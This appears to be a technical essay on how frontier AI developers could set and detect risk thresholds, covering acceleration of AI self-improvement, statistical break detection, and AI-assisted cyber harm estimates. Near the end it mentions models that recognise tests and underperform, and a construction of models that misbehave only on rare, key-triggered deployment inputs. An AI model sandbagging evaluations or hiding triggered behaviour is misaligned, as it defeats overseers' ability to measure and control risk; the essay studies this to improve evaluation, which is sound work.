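OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording gives no number, only "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still has critical levels for machine-learning research, though their wording may have changed.

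All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor that all three companies could accept: a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They derive it by counting extra progress. Twice the baseline rate for a year gives one extra year of baseline progress, and so does five times the rate for three months, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. This assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI have the same baseline in mind and that "several months" means three.

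To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The rate of improvement between two of a company's record-setting models is

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old),

where C is the score and t the release date. The floor is crossed if r is at least five times the baseline slope r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If it moved with the data, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never count as a break.

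Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, using the scores in Anthropic's system card. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, which is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66 and Mythos is well below the floor. The ratio is 3.29 when measured from Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only 61 days before Mythos.

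A slope drawn through two models is noisy. If each score is off by about a month of baseline progress, which is roughly the noise that Epoch's researchers assume in their simulations, the ratio of 2.66 has a standard error of about 0.5. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which rules out a ratio of five but not a ratio of two.

With the same noise, two releases three months apart would almost never show a fivefold rate by chance, so the floor would rarely cause false alarms. Its weakness is that it can miss real crossings. To have a 95% chance of catching a true fivefold acceleration, a developer would have to act when the measured rate reached about 3.6 times normal.

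Anterola and colleagues also warn that a company could delay a model's release to avoid setting off the trigger, so they would prefer to use the date the model became available internally. If Anthropic had released Mythos 45 days later, the ratio would have been 2.0.

### Epoch's capability score and its break detector

The index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

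score = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ),

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m the model's capability, and D_b and α_b the benchmark's difficulty and slope. This is the curve that item response theory uses, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

Adding a constant to every C and D would not change the fit, and neither would stretching the scale, so Ho and colleagues pin it down by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They fitted the model by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. (Epoch's published index uses the same method on a rescaled range.)

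The method fits a line with one break to the frontier models' scores and estimates the date of the break from the data. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the break divided by the slope before it exceeds a set value.

They tested this on simulated histories in which capabilities rise in a straight line until a date such as the start of 2027, then rise two, four or eight times as fast. A typical simulation covered ten years, with 600 models and 30 benchmarks. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores below 5% or above 95%.

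At moderate noise, and with every model accelerating, the method caught a doubling within 2 to 3 months. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised Ho and colleagues. (Their printed formula adds noise only before the break. If the simulations did the same, they made detection too easy.)

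When the simulated trend did not change, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Someone who thought an acceleration 10% likely beforehand should raise that only to about 23% after an alarm, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. The false alarms also make the 2 to 3 months less impressive, because a method that raises alarms too easily will also raise them sooner. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc, suggest replacing it with methods from sequential testing, and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

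On the real data, the method estimates a break in spring 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95 compared with the trigger threshold of 2. The 0.05 shortfall means very little, because with eight frontier models a year and the simulated noise, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.26, even before accounting for the search over break dates. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024.

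This break also affects the verdict about Mythos. The baseline in that example runs from March 2024 to February 2025, so nearly all of it falls after the break. If Anthropic's models followed the industry trend, their slope before the break was about half as steep, and Mythos's ratio against that slope would be 5.2 instead of 2.66. The choice between two reasonable baseline periods can therefore determine whether a model crosses the floor.

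Anthropic's current wording does not specify a period, but applying it requires knowing the rate of progress without AI contributions, which nobody can observe once researchers use AI every day.

### How soon a change of slope can show

The relevant n is the number of frontier models. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 benchmark scores reduce to 179 capability scores, and only the models that set a record at release trace the frontier. More test questions would make each score more precise, but some models would still arrive ahead of the trend and others behind it.

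With so few points, the same data can support opposite readings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential to the 15 frontier models in METR's time-horizon data. The curve was steepest in June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They offered this as a sign of how fragile the forecasts were, not as a forecast of their own. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. Judging by METR's estimates for mid-2025 models, that plateau would be about 4 to 7 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is already well above that.

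A short calculation gives the delay before a new slope becomes visible. Let R be the ratio of the new slope to the old one, m the number of frontier models a year, and s the noise in a score, measured in years of baseline progress. At a time T after the kink, the new trend is (R − 1)T above the old one. About mT models have appeared by then, and their squared gaps from the old trend add up to

m (R − 1)² T³ / 3.

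A one-sided test at the 5% level with 95% power needs this sum to reach about 10.8s², which gives

T ≈ ( 32.5 s² / ( m (R − 1)² ) )^(1/3).

This is the cube-root rate that Hüselitz, Li and Munk found for detecting kinks as data arrive, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the delay would require eight times as many frontier models a year, and no regulator can order that increase.

The table uses Ho and colleagues' noise of 0.05 units and trend of 0.55 units a year, so s is 0.09 years.

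| Frontier models a year | Delay for a doubling | Delay for a fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 8 | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.8 months |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tester knows the old trend exactly, knows when the kink would occur and tests for it only once. They also treat releases as continuous, whereas with four models a year, waiting for the next release may delay the alarm by up to three months.

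The formula matches the simulation study by Ho and colleagues on the effect of noise. It predicts that an eightfold increase in noise multiplies the delay by 8^(2/3), or 4, and they found 4.1. The formula also predicts that an eightfold acceleration is detected almost four times sooner than a doubling. The simulations did not show this, possibly because Ho and colleagues raised the required slope ratio along with the simulated acceleration.

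Detecting a kink is easier than measuring the new slope. If eight models are released a year, a line fitted only to those released since the kink gives the ratio R with a standard error of about 0.9 after three months, 0.3 after six and 0.1 after twelve. The error falls quickly because waiting adds models and spreads them over a longer period. After three months, an unchanged slope would have about a 13% chance of appearing to have at least doubled.

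Dating the kink is a separate problem, and the rates for two-piece lines apply to it directly. For the 2024 break, eight frontier models a year gives about 23 models. If we assume the two lines meet, the average error in the date is about 1.2 months. If progress may also have jumped slightly, noise can easily hide an error of four months.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, about five months after the estimated date of the break. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster progress, but they may have come too late to have started it. Whether they did depends on an assumption about small jumps that the data can hardly test.

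### A break in one series and not in the other

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a narrower ability more carefully, which it calls experimental research taste. The model designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. The reference for each task is the best attempt by a human expert.

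The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of how much computing they took. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier of the released models in their standard set-up, at 2.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break at the release dates of the 17 frontier models they had tested. For each date with at least three models on either side, they fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after it. They then computed an F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, and kept the date with the largest value.

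| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value, allowing for the search | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | no break fitted |
| Doubling time after the break | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | no break fitted |
| Doubling time over the whole period | not used | 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) |

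The search is the reason why an F of 7.2 is not significant. Had Jaffe and Sherburn named 11 December 2025 in advance, the standard test for 17 models would have given a p-value of about 0.008. But they tried about a dozen dates and kept the best, and even a perfectly straight trend offers a dozen chances for noise to look like a bend. To allow for this, they generated 3,000 artificial series with no break, ran the same search on each, and counted how often the largest F was at least as high. For the performance multiplier the answer was 12%. (A dozen dates can multiply a p-value by at most twelve, so a little of the increase must come from the different treatment of noise.)

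Ho and colleagues' detector also searches for the best date, but it compares the resulting slope ratio with a fixed cutoff and makes no such correction. This probably accounts for many of its false alarms.

The break in the compute multiplier is still clear after the correction, but its date is much less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on 11 December in only 48% of draws, and in most of the others it fell at a nearby release. The uncertain date makes their estimate of the slope somewhat less precise. Fixing the date would narrow the interval for the later doubling time from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months.

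Part of the change looks more like a jump than a kink. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, has a multiplier of 0.12, and GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, has 0.28. The new slope does not depend on this jump, since forcing the two lines to meet gives a doubling time of 2.5 months.

Both series come from the same runs of the same models, yet one shows progress speeding up almost fivefold and the other is compatible with no change. Both results can be true, because a p-value of 0.12 is weak evidence against a break, and models may well have improved faster at reaching a given score with less computing than at reaching higher scores.

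Whether a trigger fires, though, would depend on which series is tested, so the rule has to specify the series beforehand. A regulator who tested ten independent series at the 5% level would see at least one false break 40% of the time.

### What the trigger needs to know

A rule that triggers when progress speeds up by a given factor, such as two or five, requires estimating the ratio of the recent slope to the baseline slope. A statistically significant break in the trend is not enough, because with enough models even a 20% acceleration would be significant. The estimate requires a baseline fixed in advance and a recent period long enough to measure a slope, but not the exact date when the slope changed.

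Anterola and colleagues propose a floor of this kind. It requires only a comparison with a fixed number, not a search, so it avoids both the inflated significance and the slow rates for locating a kink. For a given pair of periods, the error shrinks as n^(-1/2), where n is the number of models, but each period has only two models. Fitting the baseline to all of a company's models from those years would help, as would waiting six months instead of three before measuring the new slope.

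The date becomes useful when the rule also depends on the cause, as Anthropic's second condition does. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether progress on benchmarks of AI research skill is speeding up as well, and whether spending on computing power changed at the same time. They add that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause, because the other risks would arrive sooner too.

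Waiting is also risky, because a developer moving at five times the baseline rate makes fifteen months of ordinary progress in the three months that the floor requires. The measurement lags too, since it records gains made before the newest model could help with research.

Anthropic avoided this delay in November by declaring its threshold met in a stock-market filing, based on expected progress. Zinner reports that an earlier version of the filing said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A forecast can trigger safeguards before any kink is visible, but outsiders then have no slope to check, and nobody can calculate the forecast's false-alarm rate.

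## A benchmark score that stands for a level of real-world harm

Faster progress matters because more capable models could do harm, and some researchers would set triggers by that harm directly. They would place the trigger at the score where expected harm becomes unacceptable. To find that score, a developer has to learn how expected harm changes with the score. This is the original cut-off problem, except that the cut-off is where expected harm reaches a set limit instead of where the odds are even.

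### A cyber model with three factors

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyber attacks as a product:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They apply it to ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and add up the results. Two of the inputs come from outside data:

- Cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound.
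- The chance of breaking into a large company comes from a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Four earlier models never completed it.

Anterola and colleagues set the rest by judgement, including how the $500 billion divides among the ten types, how many attempts AI would add (between 2% and 20% of the existing number), and how far each form of release limits attackers' access. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, nearly three quarters of it from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime. The estimate assumes no improvement in AI-assisted defence.

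Only the attacks on large companies depend on the range score. If P is the share of attempts that a model completes, the published figures imply, in billions of dollars a year,

extra harm = 49.9 + 30P.

Anterola and colleagues compare this estimate with a limit of $1 billion a year, a figure they take from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident. With public access, the estimate is 50 times the limit even at P = 0. If the developer admits only vetted customers, the estimate for Mythos Preview falls to $0.32 billion, and it would still be only about $0.4 billion at P = 1. The estimate crosses the limit at some score only if safeguards cut attackers' access to between 1.3% and 2.0% of its public level. In this model, whether the estimate exceeds the limit depends on the access figures and hardly at all on the score. Anterola and colleagues had no source for the access figures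 and want auditors to measure them.

Their proposed floor does not rely on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the full attack is distinguishable from zero, at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, to keep a single lucky attempt from triggering the rule. But that lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so one completion does trigger it. The threshold therefore also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 5% would trigger the rule 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 92% of the time with 50.

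Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would avoid this. Mythos Preview would have met that condition, but GPT-5.5 would not have. Both versions compare one model with a fixed threshold, so the cube-root limit does not apply. Neither shows how much harm that threshold represents.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided that there was too little evidence to set a floor. In the cyber model, breach records and cyber ranges tie each factor at least partly to observed events. But there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so nobody has observed how often they happen, how often they succeed or how many casualties they cause. Experts can estimate these quantities, but there is no record of outcomes that could correct their estimates.

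The available tests also cover only parts of the process. Models already score near the maximum on some written knowledge tests, but there are no agreed AI tests for the later, physical stages. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, if one stage succeeds 1% of the time, the overall chance is at most 1%, however much a model helps with the others. Setting a floor would therefore require estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, and nobody has yet collected these in a standard form. Expert uplift trials come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot replicate them.

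### Learning where harm reaches the limit

Suppose a developer did have outcome data. Each observation would be a model with a measured score and an observed amount of harm. Let f(x) be the expected harm from a model with score x, and assume only that it rises with x and has a nonzero slope where it reaches the limit. Tang, Banerjee and Michailidis (2011), in *A two-stage hybrid procedure for estimating an inverse regression function*, study this problem for engineering systems, such as finding the load at which delays in a queue become too long. When monotone regression estimates the crossing, their theorem gives an average error in large samples of

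0.413 × ( 4σ² / (f′² g n) )^(1/3),

where σ is the standard deviation of harm around the curve, f′ is the slope at the crossing and g is the density of scores there. If harm is a yes-or-no event and the limit is a 50% chance, 4σ² equals 1 and this becomes the formula for the cut-off with the fewest errors. The worst-case limit of n^(-1/3) carries over for the same reason.

Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and expected harm rises in a straight line from zero to $2 billion a year. If the limit is $1 billion a year, the right trigger is a score of 50. Harm from individual models varies around the line with a standard deviation of $1 billion. The table gives the average error in points.

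| Models with observed harm | Curve only known to rise, n^(-1/3) | Curve known to be straight, n^(-1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 16 |
| 179 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

The cyber-range comparison covers six models, and Ho and colleagues scored 179 for their capability index. The formulas are only a rough guide at n = 6. Both counts are generous values of n, because none of the six models has a harm figure attached. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that "little to no information exists" for incidents involving AI. Even with good incident reports, it would be hard to assign a harm figure to each model, because criminals can use several models at once and a year's losses do not divide neatly among them.

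As with time horizons, assuming a smoother curve improves the rate. *Two-Stage Plans for Estimating a Threshold Value of a Regression Function* (2013) reports n^(-2/5) for a smoothed version of monotone regression. Tang and colleagues reach n^(-1/2) without assuming a straight line, by taking a second round of observations at two points on either side of the first estimate. They warn that this requires being able to collect outcomes at any chosen point, which a developer placing a trigger cannot do.

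Harm data would probably also be more skewed than in the example. In a study discussed below, experts estimated the total risk from AI-assisted ransomware, and the mean of their combined distribution lay above its upper quartile. If real harms followed a log-normal distribution with that property, their standard deviation would be at least 2.3 times their mean, and the errors in the table would rise by a factor of at least 1.7 in the first column and 2.3 in the second. The average of a small sample of skewed data is also usually too low, because the sample is likely to miss the rare disasters. A trigger learned from it would tend to be too permissive.

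### The error that more data cannot remove

The sampling error in the table eventually shrinks to nothing, but errors of other kinds do not. Call their combined size B, the bias floor. When the curve is only known to rise, the total squared error is

squared error = C n^(-2/3) + B².

In the example, C is about 2,640 squared points. The two terms are equal when n = (C/B²)^(3/2). At about ten times that sample size, the total error comes within 10% of the floor, and more data hardly helps.

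| Bias floor B | n where the two terms are equal | n for a total within 10% of the floor | The same, if the curve is known to be straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 | 11,000 | 480 |
| 10 points | 140 | 1,400 | 120 |
| 20 points | 17 | 180 | 30 |

With 179 models and a floor of 10 points, the typical (root mean square) error is 13.5 points. Eight times as many models would reduce it to 11.0, while halving the floor would reduce it to 10.4.

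Testing that draws out only part of a model's ability biases the estimated trigger when the shortfall changes. A constant shortfall causes no bias because the fitted curve relates harm to measured scores, and the trigger is itself a measured score.

On the cyber range, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If testers always use the smaller budget, but attackers switch to the larger one after the developer has fitted the curve, a model that completes 14 of the 32 steps in testing could complete about 22 for an attacker. The difference is a bias of about 26 points on a 0–100 scale, which sets a floor on the error. Once there are eight models, sampling error is no larger than this bias.

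Models that behave differently when tested cause a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues note that a model may recognise an uplift trial and underperform in it, and that recent models recognise tests more often. The shortfall would then be largest for the newest models, the ones the trigger is meant for.

Unrecorded harm moves the trigger the same way overlooked dangerous cases moved the best cut-off. If a quarter of all harm goes unrecorded, the trigger in the example rises from 50 to 67. All three errors make the trigger too permissive, so they add up instead of cancelling, although better defences could lower it.

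### Dangerous behaviour that tests rarely reach

A mismatch between testing and use can hide a danger completely. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain inputs. These inputs make up at most a share ε of the tests but at least a share δ of real use, and they raise the average loss by L. The tester sees only the model's outputs and draws m test inputs at random. If none of the special inputs turns up, the two models produce the same results, so for any method

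worst-case error in the estimated risk ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

(The two-point bound derived earlier gives twice this value.) This bound barely changes while m is much smaller than 1/ε, then falls exponentially, so it follows neither an n^(-1/2) nor an n^(-1/3) rate. If one test in 1,000 contains a special input, a tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If no test contains one, the bound stays at δL/4 for every m, so it is a proven bias floor.

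Adaptive testing sped up the search for a crossing point, but it gives no such speedup here. If the special inputs are scattered at random, each new test has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the earlier results were. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers is smaller, (εL/4)(1 − mε), because in this construction the special inputs are on average as rare in deployment as in tests. Srivastava makes them rare in tests and common in deployment, even against an adaptive tester, by assuming that someone in the deployment environment holds a cryptographic key that the tester lacks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power can then do noticeably better than guessing.

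Srivastava designed these models to be as hard to test as possible, and the bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The bounds also assume that a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs gives no hint of its other behaviour, but a real model might give some.

A tester who can detect the dangerous state inside the model, even imperfectly, again gets an error of order n^(-1/2). But this method needs a sample of real use. If the tester instead samples a population that differs from real use by a total variation distance of τ, the estimated risk can be off by up to τL at any sample size.

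### Expert judgement in place of data

Defenders of risk modelling can reply that samples could never settle the question, and that experts and structural models can reduce B even though more samples can't. This argument is strong at present sample sizes. In the example, an estimate from six models with observed harm would have a typical error of about 28 points. An expert panel that was typically off by 15 points would be as accurate as an estimate from about 40 such models.

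Structure helps because it divides one hard problem into several easier ones. Nobody has a set of models with known harms, but there are records of breaches, click rates on phishing emails and completion rates on cyber ranges. Each of these gives an ordinary average whose error shrinks as n^(-1/2). Jackson and colleagues propose combining them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables leading into it. Where data are missing, experts supply the distribution, and their opinion counts as a sample of a certain size.

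This weighting shows where the method can remove bias. If an expert's estimate of a probability is off by b and counts as m observations, then after n real observations the remaining bias is

b × m / (m + n).

If an expert's estimate is off by b = 0.3 and counts as m = 20 observations, the bias falls to 0.15 after 20 real observations and 0.03 after 180. A variable with no data keeps the full bias of 0.3. The best weight is σ²/b², where σ² is the variance of a single observation, so an expert who is typically off by 0.1 on a probability near one half should count as about 25 observations. In practice, nobody knows b for questions that have never been answered.

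In phishing, for example, data corrected a forecast. Jackson and colleagues report a trial in which automated AI phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The AI matched the human experts in the trial. In earlier modelling, AI reached the human experts' click rate of 30% only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities.

The fullest test of expert judgement in this field is less encouraging. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios as Bayesian networks and asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors in one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts judged how each factor's value would change if an AI could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons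 in a workshop, and revised their answers. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts and answer the same questions.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places, so at least one group must have been wrong by more than a factor of three. The agreement on probabilities is only weak evidence of accuracy, since the language model may have learned from the same sources as the human experts.

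The human experts also disagreed with one another, and their estimates of quantities differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Those estimates were therefore least settled at the high end of the scale, where a danger trigger would be. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

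An error in estimated harm moves the trigger further when the curve is less steep. If expected harm grows tenfold every 20 points, misjudging it by a factor of three moves the trigger by about 10 points. On the straight line in the example, underestimating harm by a factor of three would keep the estimated curve below $1 billion at every score, so no model would set off the trigger.

Jackson and colleagues point to ecology, shipping and the chemical industry, where analysts have used Bayesian networks despite having little accident data. These precedents show that the networks are workable, but it is harder to establish whether they reduce bias in AI risk estimates. This is because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data set exists for validating a threshold of intolerable risk. They suggest other checks, such as giving a network the data available before a known incident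 and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident.

Another check is to estimate the same quantity in two ways and compare the results, as Anterola and colleagues do. Their cyber range gives Mythos Preview a 0.60 chance of completing an attack on a large company. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, taken from the ransomware scenario in Murray's study, gives 0.084. Part of this sevenfold gap arises because the range gives every model the same way into the network, whereas the 0.084 figure includes a 60% chance of getting in at all. Without that stage, the gap is still more than fourfold. Anterola and colleagues list the remaining gap as an open question and use the range figure in their totals.
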